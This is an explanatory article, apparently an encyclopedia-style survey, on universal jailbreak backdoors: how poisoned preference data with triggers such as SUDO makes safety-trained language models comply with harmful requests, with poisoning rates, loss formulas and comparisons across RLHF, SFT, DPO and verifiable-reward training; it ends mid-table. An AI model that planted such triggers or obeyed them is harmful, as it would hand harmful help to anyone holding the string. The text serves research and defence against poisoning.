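# Universal Jailbreak Backdoors: Planted Triggers That Make Safety-Trained Language Models Comply

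## How a chat model learns to refuse, and what a backdoor is

A universal jailbreak backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone plants in a large language model during training. The model refuses harmful requests until a prompt contains a particular secret string, and then it complies with almost any of them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks are prompts that people devise after a model's release, without tampering with the model itself. A backdoor attacker instead tampers with the training data before release. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) demonstrated this attack with a simulated malicious annotator.

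A chat model goes through several stages of training, and different people write the data for each. What an attacker can do depends heavily on which stage they can access.

### From web text to refusals

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Anyone who publishes on the open web may have written some of this text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the text corpus at more than ten trillion tokens. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), material from GitHub, pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected, licensed and private datasets, chats from users who allowed it, and text that other models generated. OpenAI's equivalent summary for GPT-6 Astra also lists a web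 crawler and private data from third parties.

Nothing in next-token prediction favours refusing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the general point that predicting a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and described the training method that later work built on.

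The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses. For safety, the prompt is a harmful request and the good response is a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write responses to roughly 13,000 prompts, which came partly from the contractors and partly from people using OpenAI's public test interface. Newer datasets are larger. The recipe for Olmo 3, a model family released with its data and code as well as its weights, has an SFT stage of 2.1 million examples, as reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). CoCoNot, one of its safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of them. Other models now write some of this kind of data. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data for post-training.

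Next the developer collects preferences. The model produces several responses to one prompt, and a person judges which are better. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. Rando and Tramèr used a public preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. In that dataset, a single annotator both wrote the prompt and chose between two responses, and so controlled both the input and the label. Paid annotators still do this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

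People cannot rate every response a model will produce in training, so the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. For each pair of responses the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, "chosen" and "rejected" are the responses the annotator preferred and passed over, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula treats σ of the score difference as the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order. The loss contains no rule about harm, so the reward model learns whatever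 features separate chosen from rejected responses in the data. If an annotator has marked a harmful response as better, training pushes the reward model to score that response higher.

The developer then trains the language model against the reward model, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The aim is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it as it stood after SFT. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that π generates for them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities over responses have moved from π₀'s; it is zero when the two agree. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving. In practice the algorithm subtracts β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) from the reward of each response, where π(y|x) is the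 probability π gives to response y after prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model within the range of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. People write only the prompts at this stage (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, all from users); the model writes the responses and the reward model scores them. The whole procedure, from preferences to PPO, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

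Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a "deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) replaces the learned reward model. The verifier might compare the model's answer to a math problem with the known answer. People or models write the tasks and the checks, and the model being trained writes the attempts. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 goes through SFT, DPO and then this stage, although the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also describes reinforcement learning on prompts with no checkable answer.

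Safety training teaches a model to refuse, and it can span several stages of training. In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. Developers may also run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but the backdoors discussed here are in the model itself.

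### The parts of a backdoor

The term "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means malicious code that lets an attacker in, for instance through a password only the attacker knows. In a neural network, a backdoor is a learned link from a trigger to a payload, not a piece of code. The trigger is a string or pattern in the input, and the payload is the behaviour it switches on, which could be gibberish, a fixed command or compliance with a harmful request. Without the trigger, the model's behaviour is unchanged.

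An attacker usually creates the link by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, where the attacker runs or modifies the training procedure and hands over a finished model. The distinction helps in judging how realistic an attack is, because someone who can post a web page or take an annotation job seldom controls the training run. Terminology is not settled, and some papers call the trigger a "key" or the payload "poison behaviour".

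Poisoning works because a model can learn to comply when a trigger is present and still refuse other harmful requests. Suppose a training set has thousands of harmful requests followed by refusals, and a much smaller number that end in an odd string and are followed by compliance. A model that refuses unless the string is present fits both groups, so it has a lower loss than a model that always refuses. Ordinary training by an honest developer therefore moves the model towards refusing only when the string is absent.

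### From stop signs to instructions

Backdoors were studied first in image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and checks its accuracy before accepting it. They trained a detector for American traffic signs on data in which stop signs with a small sticker were labeled "speed limit". With each of three sticker designs, the detector mistook more than 90% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images stayed within about three percentage points of an honestly trained detector's. It also mistook a real stop sign near their office for a speed-limit sign when they put a yellow Post-it note on it. They found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was in the picture. Some of the effect remained after they retrained the later layers on clean Swedish signs,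 with the new network classifying 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of stickered ones.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could only add a few examples. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 were enough to make face recognition systems mistake the wearer of a chosen pattern, such as a pair of reading glasses, for a chosen person more than 90% of the time. Wearing a different pair of glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

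A language model that follows instructions carries what it learns on one task over to others, which raised the new possibility that the effects of poisoned training data would carry over too. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned versions of T5, from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets and poisoned five of them. The poisoned examples were negative sentences containing the trigger phrase "James Bond", with the label switched to positive. The researchers then tested the models on thirteen classification tasks that had not appeared in training. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive.

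The paper is known for giving phrases negative polarity, as its abstract describes, but most of its experiments gave them positive polarity. The negative version produced a misclassification rate of 81%. In a stealthier version, every label was correct, so a human reviewer would have found no mistakes. The misclassification rate was then 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. A more ambitious test was designed to make models fail on any task, and the poisoned models often answered triggered inputs with only a character or two. Larger models were easier to poison in the polarity experiments, but the largest was the most resistant in the any-task experiments.

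Wan and colleagues also found partial defences. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss early in training, and discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half the poison. Retraining on the remainder reduced the misclassification rate to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. The filter depended heavily on how long the model had trained. After six epochs (passes through the data) instead of two, the poison no longer stood out, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

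None of these payloads affected refusals. A phrase that skews sentiment labels is a fairly narrow nuisance, and in early 2023 it was an open question whether a trigger could disable something as broad as safety training.

### Measuring one

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. It depends on how many tries each prompt gets. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report Pass@32, which draws 32 responses to each prompt and counts a success if any of them shows the payload. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but Pass@32 can be much higher than the single-try rate. If every prompt had a 2% chance of producing the payload on each independent try, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%.

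An attacker also wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measure this in two ways. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a similar but wrong string, like the other pair of glasses in the face recognition work. A backdoor with low near-trigger accuracy often activates on strings that only resemble the trigger, which makes it easier to find by accident.

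The invented figures below show how these fit together for a jailbreak backdoor.

| Test prompts | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless questions | answers 99 | answers 99 |
| 100 harmful requests | refuses 97 | refuses 97 |
| 100 harmful requests with a similar but wrong string | refuses 97 | refuses 95 |
| 100 harmful requests with the trigger | refuses 96 | refuses 6 |

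On harmful requests, the backdoored model has a clean accuracy of 97%, a near-trigger accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 94%. An ordinary safety test covers the top two rows, where the models' results are identical. Adding more prompts of the same sort only narrows the error bars on those rows.

Real backdoored models can look much like this. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 4-billion-parameter models pretrained on poisoned text averaged 58.5% on standard capability benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned models never produced the payload on held-out ordinary command-line requests. A tester needs the trigger to fill in the bottom row, and there are about 141 trillion candidates if the trigger is ten random lower-case letters.

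## What makes a trigger universal

Rando and Tramèr used the word "universal" for a trigger that switches off refusals in general. Other researchers use it for several different things.

### The definition

The definition rests on two compliance rates. Let D be a broad distribution of harmful requests, M the poisoned model and t the trigger. Then

C(M, t) = the probability that M complies with x + t, for a request x drawn from D

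and C(M, –) is the same probability without the trigger. The backdoor is universal if C(M, t) is high, C(M, –) is low, and both remain true on topics absent from the poisoned data.

A third rate, how often an unpoisoned model complies when the trigger is added, helps to rule out ordinary jailbreaks. If the trigger also makes that model comply, the poisoning did not cause the compliance. Rando and Tramèr found that adding their trigger, the word SUDO, did not make an unpoisoned model's answers more harmful.

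There is no agreed cut-off for "high", and an average can mislead. Suppose D covers ten topics equally. One trigger works 60% of the time on every topic, and another always works on six topics and never on the other four. Both have a C(M, t) of 60%, but only the first is universal, though it is unreliable. An attacker who asks three times with the first trigger succeeds about 94% of the time, if the tries are independent. With the second, asking again doesn't help on the four topics where it never works.

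The newest statement of the attacker's aims, in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is close to this definition. It lists three: the trigger should reliably produce answers to harmful prompts, including unseen ones; the model should stay safe and useful without the trigger; and the backdoor should survive later safety measures. The definition used here omits persistence because a backdoor can be universal when it is planted and still be removed by the next round of training. It also requires the trigger to work on unseen topics, not only unseen prompts. An unseen prompt about fraud may closely resemble examples in the poisoned data, especially if the poisoned data and the test prompts come from the same dataset. Unseen topics are a harder test, and fewer experiments include them.

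Rando and Tramèr compare the trigger to sudo, a command on Unix-like computers that runs whatever command follows it with an administrator's full rights. A universal trigger likewise gives the model permission to carry out whatever harmful request accompanies it. It does not add abilities, so the model still cannot do something it never learned to do. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it, whereas sudo normally checks that the user is on an approved list and asks for a password.

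### Any prompt, or any behaviour

"Universal" can mean that a trigger works on any prompt, or that it unlocks any behaviour the user asks for. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses the first sense when it describes a trigger as having "universal effect" because it turns the answer to every request into gibberish, the only behaviour that trigger gives its user.

Four common payloads show the difference.

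| Payload | Where the trigger works | What the model produces | Who chooses the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Any harmful request | An answer to that request | The person using the trigger, each time |
| Gibberish | Any prompt | Random text | The poisoner, before training |
| Leaking the prompt | Any prompt | A copy of the text the model was given | The poisoner, before training |
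| One fixed command | Any task where the model can issue commands | The same command | The poisoner, before training |

Only compliance is universal in both senses. A prompt-leaking trigger can only make the model copy its prompt, even though the output changes with the input. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, suggest that attackers could use such a trigger to steal a company's hidden instructions or private information in the prompt. A backdoor that Souly and colleagues built is also limited to one behavior, switching the model's output from English to German.

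The payloads also suit different attackers. A jailbreak trigger is mostly useful to the person typing the request, but a gibberish trigger can be used against other people. Zhang, Rando and colleagues describe a website owner who puts one on a page so that chatbots retrieving the page produce nonsense.

Readers who confuse the two senses can easily misread the best-known result on data poisoning. In 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, which recalls the jailbreak work of 2023, but it made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic, which took part in the study, called this a low-stakes behaviour in its summary and said it was unclear whether the same pattern would hold for bypassing safety guardrails. News coverage was less precise. Nolan (2025) wrote in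 *Fortune* that a few malicious files could teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways", which is true but easy to mistake for a claim about jailbreaks.

Souly and colleagues avoided a jailbreak payload in pretraining because a model without safety training continues harmful prompts with harmful text anyway. C(M, –) is therefore high with or without poison, and there is no gap to measure. They tested harmful compliance separately, by fine-tuning models that already refused harmful requests.

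### Planted triggers and found ones

Strings that work on many prompts also exist in models that nobody has poisoned. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text followed them. In symbols, they searched for the t that minimises

E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

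where f is the model, x an input from the dataset, ỹ the output the attacker wants, and L the loss, which is low when the model gives that output. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and uses gradients to pick promising replacements for each token, so it needs access to a model's parameters. The words "zoning tapping fiennes", placed before positive film reviews, cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

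Some of these triggers exploit unintended patterns in the training data. In one task, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Putting the word "nobody" at the start of the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label in the training set. That association arose from the way people wrote the examples, and no one had planted it. The triggers for reading-comprehension models could not be explained so simply.

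Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a similar search to overcome refusals. They looked for a suffix that would make a chat model begin its answer with an agreement such as "Sure, here is", on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing usually continues. To make the suffix universal, they optimised a single string over 25 harmful requests. The search ran for 500 steps and scored 512 candidates in each. On 100 requests not used in the search, the best suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open-weight models.

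The suffixes also worked on some models whose parameters Zou and colleagues could not see, though very unevenly. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. Those models are long out of date, but the unevenness still matters for the comparison with planted triggers, because a string found on one model may not work on another.

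Hand-written jailbreaks require no gradients. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of DAN, a long role-play prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window. Zou and colleagues describe such prompts as brittle and laborious to write. Telling GPT-4 to start its answer with "Sure, here's" raised its compliance from 8.0% to 13.1%.

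| | Who must act, and when | Search cost | Transfer to other models | What a patch can fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Someone who can alter training data, before release | None; the attacker picks the string | Only to models trained on the poison | The string, if the developer learns it |
| Universal adversarial trigger | Someone with a similar model's parameters, after training | A gradient search | Often, but imperfect | The string; any bias in the data remains |
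| Optimised suffix | Someone with an open-weight model, after release | About 256,000 candidates in Zou and colleagues' set-up | From 2.1% to 86.6% in 2023 | The string; a new search may find another |
| Hand-written jailbreak | Any user, after release | Human effort | Brittle | The known prompt and close variants |

All of these strings are reusable. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls universal jailbreak triggers "master keys" and rates them a more serious threat than jailbreaks that work on a single request. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker with a planted trigger doesn't need to search for one after release. The attacker can also choose an inconspicuous string. Found triggers are often nonsense strings. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) reports that simple filters can detect these, and it sets out to generate natural-sounding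 ones instead.

A developer who knows a planted trigger should be able to patch it easily, by blocking the string or training the model to refuse requests that contain it. The hard part is finding the string. Optimised suffixes are easier to find, because the developer can run the same search as the attacker before release. But blocking those suffixes does not remove the weakness that produced them.

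### Hard cases

A trigger that works on only one topic is a jailbreak backdoor but not a universal one. Rando and Tramèr made one by poisoning only prompts about murder, and it had limited effect on other harmful topics. If half the requests in a test concerned murder, this trigger would have an attack success rate near 50% and could be mistaken for a weak universal backdoor.

A trigger that produces only an opening word of agreement is harder to classify. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In each set, between 5 and 250 harmful prompts ended in an arbitrary trigger word and were paired with the one-word response "Sure". An equal number of harmful prompts without the trigger were paired with refusals, and the rest of the data was harmless. The training data contained no harmful answers. Tan et al. called the result a compliance-only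 backdoor.

With more than about 50 poisoned examples, nearly every triggered response began with "Sure". What came next depended on the model. The two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, went on to produce harmful text in 60–80% of cases. GPT-3.5 said "Sure" and stopped. The attack success rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

ASR ≈ P(says "Sure" | trigger) × P(harmful text follows | trigger, "Sure")

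This product is about 1 × 0.6 to 0.8 for the Llama models and about 1 × 0 for GPT-3.5. By the definition above, the Llama models have a jailbreak backdoor, while GPT-3.5 has a trigger for one fixed word. Scoring only the opening of each response would have given all of these models nearly 100%.

Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's heavier safety training taught it to separate agreeing from answering. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3.5 reproduced the poisoned examples, which end after "Sure". In that case, the Llama models' behaviour needs explaining instead. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Fine-tuning also made the 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer up to 15% of the test requests without the trigger, although the original model had refused all of them.

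In one variant, Tan and colleagues removed all the harmful prompts from the training data, so the trigger appeared only after harmless questions. The smaller Llama model still gave harmful answers to roughly 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with about 5% without it. That is too low to call the trigger universal, but its effect did generalise somewhat to harmful requests, even though the poisoned data contained none.

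*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to recover the triggers of five poisoned models. On one model, a contestant's string drew more harmful answers than the planted trigger, with an average reward of −7.1 against −5.2 (lower is more harmful), and the two strings shared no tokens. The planted trigger is still a universal backdoor, because the definition requires high compliance, not the highest possible. Whether the contestant's string belongs to the backdoor depends on how an unpoisoned version of the same model would respond to it. If that model also complied, the string would be an ordinary adversarial suffix. If it refused, the poisoning would have made the model vulnerable to strings the attacker never chose, and a patch aimed only at the planted trigger might not block them.

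### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about universal jailbreak backdoors in deployed models has four premises:

1. Someone can get the poison into the training data.
2. The model generalises from the poisoned examples to harmful requests of any kind.
3. The link between the trigger and compliance survives safety training.
4. The developer neither finds the backdoor nor removes it.

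If all four conditions hold, anyone who knows the string can get harmful answers from a model that passes its ordinary safety tests. But they must all hold for the same attack, and in most experiments researchers test one or two and assume the rest. Zhang, Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a finished model and then distributes it, so they take for granted that the attacker can insert the poison. Tan and colleagues tested generalisation but did no further safety training after planting the backdoor. The 250-document result is about how much poison an attacker needs, but the payload had nothing to do with refusals.

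The premises are also hard to satisfy together. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that poisoning post-training data allows stronger attacks but is less practical, because developers often check and curate those datasets by hand. Pretraining datasets are too large to check this way. An attacker can therefore poison them more easily by publishing web pages, but the backdoor must then survive every later stage of training. A backdoor planted in the safety data has much less training to survive, but the attacker must first be hired as an annotator.

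## Planting a universal trigger through human feedback

Rando and Tramèr presented the first universal jailbreak backdoor at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. In their simulation, one of the annotators who write harmful prompts and pick the safer response works for an attacker. This annotator ends some prompts with a secret word and, on those prompts, marks the more harmful response as the safer one. The developer then trains on the data as usual.

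Such an attacker has little control. They can only choose between two responses written by a model, and they have no access to the later stages of training. But a developer can't catch the attacker by searching for harmful text, because honest annotators write harmful prompts too.

### Reversing the reward model

The attacker wants a reward model that ranks responses correctly on ordinary prompts and in reverse when the trigger t is present:

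r(x, harmless) > r(x, harmful)

r(x + t, harmless) < r(x + t, harmful)

The attack works mainly because of the reward model's loss function. When the model scores a harmless response 2 points above a harmful one, flipping the label raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13. It also raises the slope of the loss, which sets how strongly a pair shifts the scores during training, from 0.12 to 0.88. The flipped pair therefore shifts the scores about seven times as strongly as the honest one.

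If 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned, there are 199 unpoisoned pairs for each flipped one, and they train the reward model toward the opposite ranking. The model therefore lowers its loss most by reversing the ranking only when the trigger is present.

Rando and Tramèr tested this on the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's preference dataset, which has about 42,500 conversations. They added the word SUDO to the prompts in a random subset and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured how often each scored the safer response higher.

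| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A poisoning rate of 0.5% corresponds to 212 conversations. The reward model's accuracy without the trigger hardly changes at any poisoning rate, so a developer who tested it on ordinary data would see nothing wrong.

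A reward model that is right 74% of the time would be right 26% of the time if the trigger reversed all its rankings. The 7B model is already close to 26% at 5% poison, so doubling the poison to 10% has little further effect.

Which conversations the attacker poisoned made no consistent difference. When the attacker poisoned only the most harmful ones, triggered accuracy was 49.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, worse for the attacker than random choice, and 29.0% at 3%, better than random choice. Six other triggers, from a single character to a long invented word, gave results similar to those for SUDO.

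### From the reward model to the chat model

A reversed reward model helps the attacker only if it changes the chat model. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B chat models with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models. They generated responses to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a clean reward model. They deleted the trigger before scoring, so that only the response could affect the score.

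The backdoor appeared in both sizes of chat model when 5% of the data, or about 2,100 conversations, was poisoned, ten times the amount that had already broken the reward model. It was stronger at 10%. A rate of 3% was enough when the attack was limited to prompts about murder, or when PPO training ran for two epochs instead of one. The two-epoch backdoor was weaker than the one from 5% poison and a single epoch, even though its training included more triggered prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr therefore concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training.

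The attack is harder in PPO than in reward model training because the chat model writes its own responses. Every poisoned preference pair contains a harmful response for the reward model to learn from, but in PPO the attacker supplies only the triggered prompt. If the chat model refuses, there is no harmful response to reward. For example, if 5% of the prompts contain the trigger and the model answers 1% of those harmfully, only one response in 2,000 is an example of what the attacker wants.

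The KL penalty, which keeps the chat model close to its starting point π₀, is another obstacle. For a given reward model, the policy that maximises the PPO objective is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the harmful responses to a triggered prompt all score Δ points higher than the harmless ones, it follows that

odds of a harmful response after PPO = odds before PPO × e^(Δ/β)

Suppose again that the model starts out answering 1% of triggered requests harmfully. The optimal policy answers 7% of them harmfully if Δ/β is 2, and 80% if it is 6. So a reward model can rank almost every triggered pair in the attacker's favour and still leave the chat model mostly safe, as long as the differences in score are small. Rando and Tramèr found that these differences grew with the poisoning rate. They suggest that the larger rewards, together with more triggered prompts to explore, allow the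 backdoor to emerge.

Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and thought that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker. Annotators often disagree honestly about which response is better, and they suspect that because RLHF can cope with this noise, it can also tolerate some malicious labels.

Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO and that nobody checks the labels. Both assumptions favour the attacker. A developer could prevent an annotator from controlling both the prompt and the ranking by assigning them to different people. However, Rando and Tramèr used an existing dataset, whose responses came from other models. A real attacker could write prompts to suit the model in training, and might need less poisoned data.

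The 5% threshold also depends on how they measured success. They compared the spread of reward scores with and without the trigger and did not count how many requests the model complied with, so there is no attack success rate to compare with later results. A high harmlessness score also does not always mean a sensible refusal. In their published sample responses, models trained on 10% poisoned data answered some harmful requests with only an ellipsis when the trigger was absent. Even the unpoisoned 7B model sometimes replied "Sorry, what?" They acknowledge that their RLHF training was brittle and could produce useless text.

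They released their poisoned models for further research, and Rando and colleagues later released a separate set for their trigger-finding contest.

### Can fine-tuning do it alone?

Rando and Tramèr also tried the attack without PPO, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train 7B models on the preferred responses from the datasets with 5% and 10% poison, the same rates at which the PPO attack had worked. The preferred response in a poisoned conversation is the harmful one, so the models were learning to imitate it. When tested on the same prompts, they had no universal backdoor. In a blog post, Rando and Tramèr generalized from this result, writing that "RLHF can enable universal backdoors, but SFT cannot."

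Later experiments contradict that rule. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, by adding a fixed trigger sentence to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then gave harmful answers to more than 90% of held-out questions with the trigger and to almost none without it. Tan and colleagues also used only fine-tuning in their "Sure" experiments, as did Souly and colleagues when they planted a compliance trigger in Llama-3.1-8B.

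The disagreement is most likely due to differences in the data. In Anthropic's dataset, the two responses to a prompt are often similar in quality, and even a good reward model picks the preferred one only about three times in four. Swapping them may therefore replace a mediocre answer with a slightly worse one. SFT trains only on the chosen answer, without the comparison. A reward model trains on the comparisons, so it can learn the direction of many small differences, and PPO then pushes the chat model further in that direction. In Sanderson and colleagues' data, each poisoned example replaces a plain refusal with full compliance, which is a much clearer training signal.

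Another possible reason is that Rando and Tramèr's fine-tuned models were less safe to begin with. PPO with a clean reward model raised their harmlessness scores substantially, which suggests that SFT alone had left them fairly likely to answer harmful requests. If so, a trigger could not make them much more compliant. Neither paper tests these explanations, and the two papers also measured harm differently, which may account for some of the gap.

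Some evidence still suggests that reinforcement learning carries a backdoor further than SFT does. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 200 poisoned examples to plant jailbreak backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using SFT in one version and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers in the other.

| | Requests similar to the training data | Agent and coding requests |
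|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model | 13.9% | 21.7% |
| Backdoor planted with SFT | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| Backdoor planted with reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 81.9% |

The percentages are attack success rates. The SFT backdoor worked well on familiar requests but transferred poorly to unfamiliar ones, where the reinforcement learning backdoor was strongest. Guo and colleagues think that SFT makes the model memorise particular prompts and responses, while reinforcement learning amplifies a wider range of harmful behaviour that the model already produces occasionally.

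However, the two backdoors are hard to compare directly because they used different kinds of trigger. The reinforcement learning trigger was a long set of instructions that had some effect even without poisoning. On one benchmark, it raised an unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 23% to 31%. Poor transfer also can't explain Rando and Tramèr's failure with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because their test prompts came from the same dataset as their training prompts.

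Guo and colleagues compared all three routes and found that SFT was the most efficient, needing only about 50 examples, and that RLHF was the hardest. This fits with the difficulty of getting a backdoor through PPO.

Poisoning the SFT data can make that step easier. Sanderson and colleagues found that flipping 5% of the preference pairs had no meaningful effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after PPO if the SFT data was clean. A backdoor planted in SFT also almost disappeared after PPO with a clean reward model. The trigger worked when they poisoned both stages. The odds formula suggests this is because poisoned SFT data makes harmful responses to triggered prompts more common before PPO starts, so a poisoned reward model has more of them to reinforce.

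This result conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's. They also included the poisoned conversations in their SFT data, but they say in a footnote that the attack works even when that data is clean. One difference is that Sanderson and colleagues' models had learned from thousands of explicit refusals before PPO began, so they may have produced harmful answers too rarely for the reward model to matter.

### Preference training without a reward model

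DPO removes the step that gave the attacker so much trouble. Its loss is

−log σ( β · log( π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ) − β · log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) )

Each term compares the probability of a response under the model in training, π, with its probability under the starting model, π₀. In a flipped pair, the harmful response is the chosen one, so training favours that text directly, without the model having to generate it first.

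However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, which limits what the attacker gains. The loss can fall even when the harmful response becomes less likely, for example if the harmful response becomes half as likely and the refusal a tenth as likely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes this kind of effect.

 

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the payload was a negative opinion about AI whenever the topic came up, and 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. A Qwen model preferred the poisoned response in 1.3% of the pairs before DPO and 99.6% afterwards, but it produced the payload much less reliably when it wrote its own answers to new prompts.

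Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three related methods, and questioned the methods' robustness. The best-known comparison with PPO is *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* by Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024). They report in their abstract that attacks on PPO-based methods require poisoning at least 4% of the data, while 0.5% is enough for DPO.

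The 0.5% figure applies to an attacker who chooses the poisoned examples carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on the clean data. They used it to find the pairs where the model most strongly favoured the chosen response, and flipped those. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the triggered responses from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for Llama 2 7B:

| Poison | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
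|---|---|---|
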